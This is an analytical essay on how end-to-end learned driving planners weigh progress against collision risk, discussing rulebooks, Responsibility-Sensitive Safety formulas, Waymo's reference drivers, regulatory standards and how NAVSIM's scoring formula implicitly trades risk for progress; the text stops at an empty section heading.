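# Assuring the Objectives of End-to-End Learned Planners in Autonomous Driving

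## Learned driving planners and the problem of checking their objectives

The planner in a driving system chooses the vehicle's path and speed for the next few seconds. Suppose a delivery van has stopped in the lane ahead on a two-way street. The car can wait behind the van and lose time, or it can cross the centre line and briefly enter a lane where other people have the right of way. Most human drivers could not state the rule they follow when they make this choice. Engineers used to write such a rule for the car. Many developers now train a neural network to produce the path instead, so no engineer has specified how much risk the car may take to save a given amount of time. The developer, and eventually a regulator, still needs good grounds for thinking that the network balances risk and time the way people intended.

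### What each kind of planner bases the choice on

A hand-written planner typically generates a set of candidate paths, scores each one with a cost function (a formula the engineers wrote) and follows the one with the lowest score. Suppose the formula adds 1 point per second of delay, 5 points per second spent over the centre line, and 10,000 points multiplied by the estimated probability of a collision. If the van will stay for a minute, waiting scores 60 points. Going round it takes four seconds over the line, which scores 20 points plus the collision term. The car therefore crosses whenever it estimates the chance of a collision at less than 1 in 250. That threshold is dangerously high, but anyone with the code can work it out and raise the collision multiplier to ten million, which lowers the threshold to 1 in 250,000.

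But the formula needs a term for everything that matters. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Tesla's head of AI, Elluswamy (2025), showed a car moving into the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle, a real case very like the van. He argued that it is hard to write explicit code that weighs the unpleasantness of the puddle against the risk of the oncoming lane. Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, called this a "tiny trolley problem" and added that the car cannot rely on the oncoming lane looking empty if it cannot see far enough along it. Even ordinary braking involves a preference, since a car can brake late and hard or early and gently, and the right balance changes with speed. Elluswamy gave this difficulty as a reason why Tesla abandoned hand-written planning, but conceded that the old approach was much easier to debug.

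A planner trained by imitation learning needs no cost function for driving. In behaviour cloning, the simplest version, the network receives recorded sensor data and proposes a path, and training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between that path and the one the human driver took. At the van, the trained network does roughly what the recorded drivers did at similar obstructions. If they edged out early to see past the obstruction, the car will too. The trade-off therefore comes from the mix of drivers the developer happened to sample.

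Copying human drivers has known weaknesses. The same view of a junction can call for a left or right turn depending on the route, so developers also give the network a route command. Errors also compound. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that a car that drifts off the human's line reaches positions that are rare in the training data, where it drives worse and drifts further. An earlier system, ChauffeurNet, countered this by adding artificial disturbances to the training data, which gave the network examples of how to recover. The network can also learn to rely on the wrong cue. For example, drivers often pull out round a van just after the car in front does, so a network may learn to follow that car instead of checking that the lane is clear. The mistake may not show until the car in front takes the last safe gap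 and the network pulls out after it.

Reinforcement learning trains a network to maximise a number called the reward. Engineers might add points for distance covered and subtract a great many for a collision. The network then drives, usually in a simulator, and training makes the actions that led to higher totals more likely. A reward is similar to a cost function with the sign reversed, but the hand-written planner calculates its costs at the van, while the reward usually remains in the training software, where it shaped the network months earlier. The car's behaviour at the van depends on that reward and on the simulated obstructions the network practised on, including how the simulated oncoming drivers behaved.

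Most developers combine imitation with reinforcement learning. Guan and colleagues find that imitation has been more dominant, and that reinforcement learning has been most useful as an addition to it, for interacting with other traffic and recovering from the planner's own mistakes. Momenta (2026), a Chinese supplier of driving software, describes moving its R7 system from "Imitation" to "Imagination". The company first trains a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will unfold, and then runs reinforcement learning inside it. Momenta says it aims to surpass human performance in rare, extreme situations, so human driving no longer fully describes what the planner should do.

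### Modular, end-to-end and hybrid designs

How a developer trains the planner is separate from how the planner connects to the rest of the system. In a modular design, a perception module finds the van and other road users, a prediction module forecasts their movements, a planning module chooses a path and a control module follows it. Each module passes a simplified description to the next. Engineers can inspect these descriptions, but simplifying them loses information. PlusAI (2026), which has a commercial interest because it sells an end-to-end alternative, notes that if the perception module fails to label something, the prediction and planning modules may never receive information about it.

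An end-to-end design trains the whole chain, from sensor data to path, for the final driving result. People use the term loosely. In the narrow sense, it means one network that turns camera images directly into steering. In the broader sense that Guan and colleagues adopt, the system may still contain object lists and maps, provided that training ties them to the driving result. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov also says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that the phrase describes a training strategy, and that a developer can keep separate modules and still train them end to end. A hybrid design keeps some of that inspectable structure or adds a separately built safety function alongside the learned planner.

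Among the main developers, Tesla makes the strongest claim to using a single network. According to Elluswamy, the network takes in video from eight cameras, navigation instructions, speed and sound, and outputs the next steering and acceleration commands. Wayve, a London company, describes its system similarly. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, an interviewer summarized it as sensors in, motion out and one huge network between them. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, accepted the summary, but only "at a very simple level", since the architecture also has to support an argument that the car behaves safely. Momenta, in describing its own system, emphasizes the world model and the reinforcement learning inside it.

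Waymo and NVIDIA describe hybrid systems that combine end-to-end learning with separate safety components. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model trained end to end that also produces explicit objects and road layouts, with a separate layer on the vehicle that checks each proposed path. NVIDIA uses an end-to-end stack for the core driving and runs a "classical" safety stack in parallel.

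Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, warns that pure end-to-end systems risk failures nobody can explain. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said such systems had not met the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. Waymo has more driverless miles behind that judgement than its rivals, though Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with a long head start. Understanding AI suspects that Waymo and the end-to-end developers both exaggerate the difference between their systems, and notes that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system" about which little is public. The dispute matters less for the van than it might seem, because a trained network proposes the path in all five systems, so all five developers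 have a learned trade-off to account for. They differ in how much of the network's working they can inspect and in what else on the vehicle can overrule it.

### Driver assistance, automated driving and the operational design domain

The same planner can have very different responsibilities depending on the system that uses it. A driver-assistance system steers, brakes and accelerates while a human supervises and remains responsible for the driving. An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task while engaged. The industry's numbered levels put driver assistance at level 2 and below and ADSs at level 3 and above. At level 3, a human must take over when the system signals, while a level 4 system must be able to reach a safe stop by itself. Labels such as "level 2++" are marketing terms for capable driver-assistance systems that a human still supervises.

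Product names are a poor guide to whether a system still needs a human driver. According to *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars* (Popa, 2026), Wayve's software will reach production Mercedes cars within two years as driving assistance. In September 2026, Wayve also began carrying Uber passengers in London in what the press called robotaxis. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that these cars hold private hire licences, which legally require a human driver. Britain's permit route for driverless services went unused. By contrast, Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had begun taking passengers with no safety monitor aboard by early 2026, according to Elluswamy.

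Supervision limits what anyone can learn about the trade-off. If the car starts to edge round the van at a bad moment and the human brakes, the trip ends without a crash and nobody sees what the planner's choice would have led to. Waymo argues for this reason that driving with no human in the car reveals situations that supervised driving hides.

Any claim about a planner must also state the setting it applies to. The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is designed to drive. Wayve (2026) partly describes this domain for its London rides, which cover anywhere in the city except airports. A full description would add conditions such as rain, darkness and roadworks. Crossing the centre line on a 20 mph street with a long view differs from crossing it on a fast rural road just before a bend, so evidence from the first is of little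 use in judging the second.

### Four trade-offs that can differ

"The planner's objective" can refer to at least four things.

The desired trade-off is the one people would endorse on reflection. It is hard to decide whose endorsement should count, since a late passenger and an oncoming cyclist may disagree about how the car should handle the van. Companies also have a stake in progress. The Chinese carmaker XPENG (2026) advertises a 23% gain in driving efficiency for its latest system alongside claims about safety.

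The written trade-off is the one the developer puts in a specification. It might allow the car to cross only to pass a stationary obstruction, and only with a clear view for the whole manoeuvre. It will leave out some of what people want. For example, it probably does not mention a van whose driver has just got back in and is about to pull away.

The rewarded trade-off is the one the training signal favours. In imitation learning, it depends on the habits of the recorded drivers, including those who break the specification. In reinforcement learning, it depends on both the reward and the simulator. If simulated oncoming cars always brake for a car in their lane, pulling out in front of them scores well however large the collision penalty is, because the collisions never happen. An engineer could not find this problem by reading the reward formula alone.

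The shown trade-off, also called the "learned objective", is the trade-off that best describes the finished planner's choices across situations. The term "learned objective" does not assume that the network contains an explicit goal. The shown trade-off can differ from the rewarded one because training covers a finite set of scenes, and a habit like following the vehicle ahead can receive the maximum reward in all of them.

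Estimating how a planner trades delay against collision risk takes many observations. Suppose a planner behaves as if one collision were equal to C seconds of delay, and going round a van would save 40 seconds. It would then go round whenever 40 is greater than the collision probability multiplied by C. If it goes round at a risk of one in a million, that shows only that C is below 40 million. If it refuses at a risk of one in 100,000, C is at least 4 million. More choices narrow the range, but only if the observer knows what collision probability the planner's behaviour reflected each time, and an end-to-end network may not compute one.

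### Why a crash does not identify a wrong objective

That last gap is a serious one. A car that goes round the van into the path of a cyclist may have given collisions too little weight, or it may have given them plenty of weight and put the chance of one at almost nothing. The tyre marks are the same. At least five kinds of fault can lie behind such an event:

- Perception. The system did not detect the cyclist, perhaps because the van hid her. As Thirumalai told Axios, the AI "can only make sense of what it sees".
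- Prediction. The system detected the cyclist and forecast that she would stop. Elluswamy shows the opposite case, a Tesla braking hard for a car that had begun to spin but had not yet hit the barrier. A system that read the spin as a lane change would have braked later, with exactly the same regard for safety.
- Missing rule knowledge. To a planner without the relevant rule, a school bus with its lights flashing is one more large vehicle blocking the lane.
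- Human advice. A remote assistant, a distant human who advises a driverless car while it goes on driving itself, may have confirmed that the way round was clear.
- The trade-off itself. The system had an adequate picture of the scene and took a risk that people would not accept.

A crash can also be someone else's fault entirely, or the result of worn brakes.

Perception faults and bad trade-offs need different repairs. A developer who mistakes a perception fault for a bad trade-off will raise the collision penalty and get a car that drives too cautiously but still fails to detect cyclists behind vans. In a modular or hybrid system, engineers can check whether the cyclist was on the object list. For a single network, Tesla's approach is to prompt it for additional outputs, such as the objects around the car or an explanation in plain language. Elluswamy calls these outputs auxiliary, since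 only the control actions move the car. If the cyclist appears in them, the network contained that information, but the steering may not have depended on it.

A clean record is ambiguous in the same way. A car may have driven around a hundred vans without incident because it judges the gap well, or because there was no oncoming traffic.

Developers therefore need an argument that draws on more than outcomes. This usually takes the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a learned planner, developers must argue, as part of the safety case, that the trade-off the planner shows stays close enough to the intended one throughout the operational design domain. In rough order, the developer states the intended trade-off, turns it into a training signal, tests what the planner has learned, adds checks that run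 while the car drives, and studies the disengagements and crashes that follow. The developer uses all of this to build the safety case, and regulators judge it. Failures in service then show where the argument was wrong.

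## Stating the intended trade-off between progress and safety

Before a developer can argue that a planner learned the intended trade-off, someone has to write that trade-off down. "Drive safely without holding people up" is too vague to test, since it could justify either waiting behind the delivery van for ten minutes or pulling out round it immediately. Developers and regulators can write the trade-off more exactly as a weighted cost, a priority order, a safe-distance formula or a comparison with a human driver.

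### Weights and priority orders

A weighted cost, like the one in the van example, can compare any two paths, even when the risks are uncertain, and it makes the trade-off explicit enough for people to dispute. The drawback is that a long enough delay can outweigh any safety violation. At 1 point per second of delay and 5 points per second over the centre line, a minute's wait counts the same as twelve seconds over the line. Engineers can raise the second number, but some longer delay will still outweigh those twelve seconds. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit et al., 2026) notes that the driving benchmarks nuPlan and NAVSIM combine collisions, progress and comfort in this way. It objects that weights show roughly how important each objective is without stating which must take priority.

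A priority order does state the intended trade-off. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) described the method they used at nuTonomy, a self-driving company, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Each rule is a function that scores a complete outcome, including everyone else's movements. The score is zero if the outcome complies and higher for worse violations. A rulebook ranks these rules. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. A car that cannot stop for an obstacle will cross a double solid line to avoid it, because the collision rule ranks above the line rule. Ranking the collision rule above travel time likewise means that no saving in time could justify a collision.

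Their example priority order for an urban taxi puts human safety at the top and comfort and progress at the bottom. They consider everything in between open for discussion, and think regulators should settle the priorities that concern safety and liability after a public debate. The company's working rulebook had about 15 rules. Covering Massachusetts or Singapore fully would take roughly 200, including rules as specific as "do not scare farm animals".

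The order of the rules can greatly change what the planner does. In one test, Censi and colleagues made two vehicles suddenly appear to the planner about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, too close for the car to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit more slowly. When at-fault collisions ranked as worse than collisions caused by others, it stayed in its lane, where the impact would be faster. A company might favour the second rulebook for legal reasons, but the people in either vehicle probably would not, because it leads to the faster impact.

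Strict ranking also causes problems when the top rule measures the probability of a collision. Every journey carries some risk, so if progress ranks below that rule, any reduction in risk justifies any delay, and the best plan is never to set off. A developer can fix this by counting only the risk above some tolerable level p₀, so that the violation is max(0, p − p₀), where p is the collision probability. Progress can then influence the choice between plans whose risk is below p₀. But p₀ now sets the trade-off between safety and progress, as the collision weight did before, and the developer has to justify its value.

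*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) both treat weighted costs and strict orders as special cases of a rulebook. Rules of equal rank give a weighted cost, and a complete ranking gives a strict order. A developer can also combine the two, ranking injury first and letting delay and comfort trade against each other lower down. Chang and colleagues use weights to score a ranking. They give each rule a weight of 2 to the power of the number of rules below it, so four ranked rules get 8, 4, 2 and 1, and breaking the top rule carries a larger penalty than breaking the other three together. These weights preserve the ranking only because each rule is counted as either broken or kept.

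The wording of a single rule can also change the result. For the rule about keeping clear of other vehicles, Chang and colleagues measured the violation either at its worst moment or as a sum over the whole path. Measuring the worst moment favours a path with no very close pass, while summing penalises a path that is slightly too close throughout. Chang and colleagues found that their rules and rankings agreed well with a public dataset of human preferences between paths. This is decent evidence that the rules capture how people judge driving, although those judgments may themselves be poor.

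### A safe distance as a formula

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, took a different approach at Mobileye, a supplier of driving technology. Their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) sets a limit that the car must respect and leaves the planner free within it. It is a mathematical reading of the legal duty of care, under which a driver has to allow for the reasonable mistakes of others but not for everything they could physically do. The simplest rule gives the safe gap behind another car:

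d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

- d is the smallest safe gap between the two cars, or zero if the formula gives a negative number.
- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the least braking the rear car will then apply.
- b_max is the hardest braking the rear car assumes of the front car.

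The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, and the third is its braking distance from the higher speed it may have reached by then. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (about 45 mph), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates to 21 m/s and covers 10.25 m before braking, and the front car stops in 25 m. If b_min is 4 m/s², the rear car needs about 55 m to brake to a stop, and the safe gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 m. If b_min is 6 m/s², the braking distance falls to about 37 m and the safe gap to about 22 m.

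The two gaps differ only in the value assumed for b_min. With cars 5 m long, the larger gap allows about 1,590 cars an hour along a lane and the smaller one about 2,670. But if the developer assumes 6 m/s² and a wet road allows only 4, the smaller gap is too short. In the worst case the formula covers, the rear car hits the stopped front car at about 12 m/s (27 mph). Choosing b_min therefore means trading progress against risk, although it may look like simply describing the brakes.

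Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state explicitly that the parameters control a trade-off between soundness and usefulness, and that regulators should set them. If b_max were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally.

Under these assumptions, RSS comes with a proof that the rear car cannot hit the front car if both keep to certain limits. When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must keep its acceleration at or below *a* during the response time, then brake at *b_min* or harder until the gap is safe again. The front car must never brake harder than *b_max* or reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, to confirm that no collisions occur along the direction of travel. The proof does not establish how slippery the road is or whether the cameras measured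 the gap correctly.

At the van, the rule for oncoming cars applies. It adds the response and braking distances of both cars, with harder braking assumed for the car on the wrong side. If each car travels at 10 m/s, with the same ρ and a as before, and the passing car can brake at 6 m/s² and the oncoming car at 3 m/s², the safe gap is about 41 m. The cars close on each other at 20 m/s, or 80 m during a pass that takes four seconds in the oncoming lane, so the pass has to begin with about 120 m of clear road.

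*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as separating assertive driving, which a society accepts, from aggressive driving, which it does not. The formula is much less helpful for deciding how assertive a car should be within the accepted range. A car that waits indefinitely behind a stopped van keeps every safe distance, so the developer still needs a separate statement about progress.

### A human driver as the yardstick

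Engineering standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, stress that safety in this sense is relative, because some risk always remains and a developer who tried to remove it through extreme caution would sacrifice mobility. Regulators have mostly preferred to compare the system with a human driver. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, and the EU's 2022 rules treat risk as unreasonable if the overall level for occupants and other road users is higher than in a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Management Core*, point out that the EU rules require manufacturers to define their own acceptance criteria, although nobody has yet concisely defined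 what level of risk is unreasonable.

A positive risk balance is a different test, which requires roads to be safer overall with the system than without it. British law requires both kinds of improvement. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the government must frame its safety principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and road safety in Great Britain is better than it would otherwise be.

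Matching a careful driver and reducing injury crashes overall are different tests, and a system can pass one but fail the other. Suppose careful drivers have one injury crash per million miles, and drivers as a whole, including drunk and distracted ones, have two. A fleet with 1.5 would reduce injury crashes if it replaced a typical mix of drivers, but it would be less safe than a careful driver. A fleet that matched the careful driver could still increase injury crashes if cheap rides drew enough people off trains.

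The UN's 2026 draft rules for automated driving also use the human comparison. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), their central principle is that the system may not pose an unreasonable safety risk and must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. This wording excludes the average driver as a target, since the average includes people who are neither competent nor careful. It gives no method for determining what a competent and careful driver would have done at the van.

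A July 2026 proposal for the UN's guidance on the rules leaves manufacturers to decide how to determine and apply the competent and careful driver standard. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the standard is a general, technology-neutral comparison, and manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply it, allowing for national differences. They may specify a reference driver, usually as a computer model, and compare the system's performance with it. They may also use a behaviour-based approach, which starts from how a competent and careful driver behaves, or combine the two. The proposal presumes neither approach to be better.

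Britain's draft principles take the behaviour-based approach. The government's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* groups the expected behaviours under five themes: vehicle control; anticipating, perceiving and reacting to hazards; obeying traffic rules; interacting with other road users; and adapting to road conditions. A list like this covers ordinary decisions, such as whether to edge out round a van, but people can disagree about whether a car has complied. A reference driver provides a numerical standard, but usually only for the few seconds after something has gone wrong. The flexibility of the draft principles is sensible because systems differ so much, but it also lets two manufacturers satisfy the same principle with noticeably different trade-offs between progress and safety.

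### Waymo's reference drivers

Waymo has published the most detailed work on reference drivers. Its *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) presents the company's first model, NIEON (non-impaired, eyes on conflict), as an ideal human state, with the response time and evasive action of a sober driver who never looks away from the danger. Response time is measured from when events depart from what the driver expected, for example when a car that should have given way keeps coming. Few people drive like this all the time, so NIEON is a stricter standard than the average driver. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) used it as the benchmark in reconstructed fatal collisions.

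In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a successor to NIEON. NIEON mainly models when a human would react, while ReD also models what the driver does next and how the driver adjusts as the situation changes. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying model. The simulated driver judges another vehicle's motion from how large the vehicle looks and how fast it grows in view, so the driver misses small speed differences at long range. The driver then imagines many possible futures for that vehicle, with a bias towards those in which it obeys the rules. As the driver's current plan looks worse against those futures, "surprise" accumulates. Once it passes a threshold, the driver compares a limited number of new plans and picks the best.

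Schumann and colleagues' model ranks plans by a set of preferences. These favour a desired speed, staying in lane, gentle control and safe margins, strongly penalise collisions, and place some value on gaining information. The yardstick therefore has its own trade-off between progress and safety. It tends to brake at low speeds and swerve at high ones, because braking from high speed loses more progress. The researchers set the parameters by hand to fit human behaviour in two kinds of conflict. Without further tuning, the model also reproduced human reactions in a third, in which a car turned right into the driver's path, with median reaction times generally within 0.2 seconds of the human ones.

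The model also reproduced human failures. In one simulator scenario, an oncoming vehicle cut across the driver's lane at a moderate angle that left no clear way out, and most of the human participants crashed. The model crashed in 82.3% of runs. When the researchers let it consider ten times as many plans, the crash rate fell to 51.6%.

In another test, they removed the model's bias towards expecting others to obey the rules. The model then avoided nearly every collision in the right-turn scenario, but it drove with unrealistic caution in ordinary traffic because it had to plan for every car that could conceivably swerve into it. Human drivers make progress by trusting each other to follow the rules, and they react late when that trust is misplaced.

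The model therefore describes people well, but it is less clear that it describes what Waymo calls a *careful and competent* driver, because Schumann and colleagues fitted it to drivers in general and did not select the careful ones. If the model crashes four times in five in some situation, a system could match it there and still crash often. The published model also assumes that the other vehicle does not react to the driver, so it leaves out the negotiation drivers use to settle many encounters at a parked van. Waymo's earlier model of routine driving, in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, is closer to that case because it covers how people make progress when they cannot see the whole road.

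### Solid lines, speed limits and excess caution

Ranking progress last is too simple when a car has to pass an obstruction. In Censi and colleagues' example rulebook for a car that meets an obstacle in its lane, path length ranks lowest, but a rule against being blocked ranks highest, above lane keeping and clearance from the obstacle. The car may therefore cross the line to avoid being stuck, but not to save a few seconds. In the van's case, somebody has to decide when waiting turns into being stuck, and whether a driver walking back to the van changes the answer.

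In the same experiments, they had the planner pass a stationary vehicle under two priority orders. When clearance ranked above lane keeping, the car crossed the lane boundary to leave more room. With the order reversed, it stayed in its lane and passed close to the vehicle. Neither choice is obviously right, since crossing the boundary exposes the car to oncoming traffic and staying in the lane endangers anyone who steps out from behind the vehicle. The Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle is easier to judge by this method. Chang and colleagues interpret its behavior as putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road, which an order with comfort at the bottom would not allow.

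Speeding to match the traffic is a harder case. Suppose the limit is 45 km/h and everyone is doing 55. Driving at the limit may invite tailgating and risky overtaking, but a car that crashes at 55 has about 49% more kinetic energy. Censi and colleagues would score the violation by how long the car stays above the limit, and perhaps by how far above it goes, so that when speeding is justified, the car does it as briefly as possible. If safety ranks strictly above law, even a tiny net gain in safety would justify speeding. A weighted cost function would also let the passenger's hurry count. The RSS following rule doesn't settle whether to speed, because it gives a safe gap for any speed. British law leaves less room for speeding, since the Act's self-driving test requires a vehicle to travel both safely and legally, as Lewis Silkin explains. A developer there would struggle to defend a written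 policy of routine speeding, even if many careful human drivers speed.

A car can also be too cautious, so a manufacturer cannot resolve every uncertainty by making it wait. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car that changes lane only if nobody else would have to adjust their speed. In dense traffic it would never find a gap, and it would confuse and block the drivers behind it. The draft UN regulation had a provision on unreasonable disruption of traffic, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a May 2026 proposal for guidance on that provision.

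Waymo has moved its cars away from excess caution. In late 2025 Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at the company, told the Wall Street Journal that it had been trying to make them "confidently assertive", which he considered necessary for operating at scale in busy San Francisco. The change could come from better prediction of who will give way, which lets a car take smaller gaps at the same risk, or from a different trade-off between progress and safety, which lets it take them at a higher risk. A passenger would notice the same brisker driving in both cases. To tell the two apart, an outsider would need to know the risk the planner estimated before and after the change, and how accurate those estimates were.

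### Who bears the risk

Comparing total injuries from automated cars and human drivers can hide a transfer of risk from some people to others. Suppose human drivers in a city cause 100 serious injuries a year, 70 to people in vehicles and 30 to pedestrians and cyclists. If automated cars replace them and the figures become 40 and 40, total injuries fall by a fifth, which is a positive risk balance, but injuries to pedestrians and cyclists, who did not choose the product, rise by a third. Nolte and colleagues discuss a related objection from Philip Koopman and William Widen, who argue that net harm is too narrow a basis for judging the safety of automated vehicles.

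Nolte and colleagues reply that existing definitions of risk allow for more than net physical harm, because "harm" can include the violation of things people value, such as mobility or legality. That widens what a developer counts, but the developer could still add everything into one total. A better reply is that a competent and careful driver does not endanger cyclists to protect passengers, so this standard is not an average. That reply works if the assessor applies the standard to each kind of encounter, but it works less well under the wording of Regulation 157, where the "overall level of risk" covers occupants and other road users together.

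The most direct remedy is to set a separate limit for each group. Chang and colleagues already have one rule for collisions with pedestrians and cyclists and another for collisions with vehicles, so a developer can prevent gains on one from offsetting losses on the other. However, it is difficult to gather enough evidence for each limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that it would take more than 30 million miles of driving to show statistically that a system matches the human rate of fatal accidents. Showing the same for a group that suffers a fifth of those accidents would take about 150 million miles.

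## Putting the trade-off into the training signal

A written specification affects the network only through a training signal, which can come from human driving, a reward or a judge's preferences between paths. A developer can train the same planner on all three, and each can introduce a trade-off that nobody intended.

### Copying human drivers

Since an imitating planner learns the habits of the recorded drivers, the choice of drivers matters. Guan and colleagues describe a method called Learning From All Vehicles, which trains on the paths of every vehicle the recording car could detect. This provides many more examples, but the planner then also copies passing drivers, who may be less careful than the ones the developer hired. Another method, Learning by Cheating, first trains a teacher that has access to the true state of the simulated world, then trains a camera-based student to copy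 it. If the lane beyond the delivery van is empty, the teacher has that information and will pull straight out. The student learns to do the same from camera images that show only the back of the van.

The measure of closeness also matters. Suppose half the recorded drivers go round the van and travel 30 metres in four seconds, while the other half wait. If training minimises the average squared distance from the human path, the best single answer is a 15-metre path that no driver in the data took, and it could leave the car straddling the centre line. Planners that propose several paths, or pick one from a fixed list, can avoid this problem.

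Developers also choose which scenes to train on. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of that name, starts from 120 hours of recorded city driving and applies two filters based on the benchmark's score, which runs from 0 to 1. The first removes a scene as too easy if a car that kept its speed and heading would score above 0.8. The second removes a scene if the human driver's path scores below 0.8, to exclude labelling errors and scenes with no acceptable solution. About 103,000 training scenes remain.

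These filters make sense for a benchmark, but they remove more scenes of waiting than of setting off. When the car starts at a standstill with no room to move, standing still scores well, so the first filter removes the scene. If there is room and the human waits anyway, perhaps out of courtesy to another driver, the human's path scores at most 0.58 under the formula below, so the second filter removes the scene. Scenes in which the human sets off mostly survive, so waiting is rarer in the data the planner imitates than it was in the original driving.

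Even so, imitation can produce a planner that makes less progress than the people it copies. Human drivers score 87.5 out of 100 for progress on NAVSIM's test scenes. *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) starts with an imitation-trained planner that scored 81.7, and describes it as braking early and stopping short of where a competent human would stop. The cause is unclear. A common remedy is to continue training with a reward.

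### The NAVSIM score as a reward

Many recent planners use NAVSIM's score as that reward, as well as for testing. The planner receives sensor data from one moment of a real drive and proposes a path for the next four seconds. A simulator moves the car along the path while the other road users repeat what they did in the recording, whatever the car does. The Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS) for the scene is:

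PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 0 if it hits a road user.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 if it leaves.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, divided by the distance that a hand-written planner called PDM-Closed could cover safely. It cannot exceed 1.
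- TTC (time to collision) is 1 if the car would never come within a set time of a collision by holding its speed and heading, and 0 otherwise.
- C (comfort) depends on whether acceleration, and the rate at which it changes, stay within limits.

*S2Planner* (2026) gives the same formula and states that it applies to each scene separately, so a planner's average sub-scores are not enough to calculate its overall PDMS.

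The formula implicitly trades collision risk against progress. With everything else perfect, a path with 80% progress scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 11/12, and a path with full progress scores 1. Suppose the planner meets twelve scenes that look alike, and in one of them the faster path hits someone. The slower path earns 12 × 11/12 = 11 points. The faster path also earns 11, with full marks in eleven scenes and nothing in the other. A planner that maximised its expected score would therefore accept up to a 1-in-12 chance of hitting someone to gain the last fifth of its progress. For a collision with a static object, which only halves the score, it would accept up to a 1-in-6 chance.

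Near misses also lower the score. A stationary car with a safe time to collision scores (0 + 5 + 2)/12 = 7/12, and a car that makes full progress but fails the time-to-collision test scores the same, (5 + 0 + 2)/12. Standing still on a clear road would therefore tie with squeezing past a cyclist.

These are properties of the score, not measurements of how any planner behaves. *NAVSIM* defends the weights by noting that the top three entries in its 2024 competition would have kept their places with equal weights. That is a good defence of a ranking, but it doesn't show what a planner learns by maximising the score.

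The progress term also sets a higher standard than human driving, so a planner can gain reward by going further than the people did. Human drivers average only 87.5% of the distance covered by PDM-Closed, which has access to the true positions of other road users. The score leaves out some dangers. A four-second scene is unlikely to include a head-on meeting that happens eight seconds after the planner goes round the van. The score also excludes most collisions in which another car hits the planner's car from behind, and it has no term for traffic lights or stop signs.

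Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, use an extended score, EPDMS, that fills some of these gaps:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

The new terms cover driving direction (DDC), traffic lights (TLC), lane keeping (LK) and two kinds of comfort (HC and EC). Progress now makes up 5/16 of the average, so completing the last fifth of it raises the expected score by as much as a 1-in-16 chance of a collision lowers it.

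Cao and colleagues also waive a penalty if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene. One of their reasons is that a driver may properly enter the opposite lane briefly to get round a static obstacle, as with the van. The waiver lets human judgment correct a crude rule, but it also excuses a planner for running a red light if the recorded driver ran it. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (November 2026) still describes the score with this filter.

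Scores from different papers may not be comparable, because the benchmark's maintainers later corrected the filter. *DriveFuture* (2026) reports scores from before and after the correction separately. The difference can be large. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) lists an older planner, TransFuser, at 76.7, while Ye and colleagues list it at 84.0 with identical sub-scores.

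### What planners learned from different rewards

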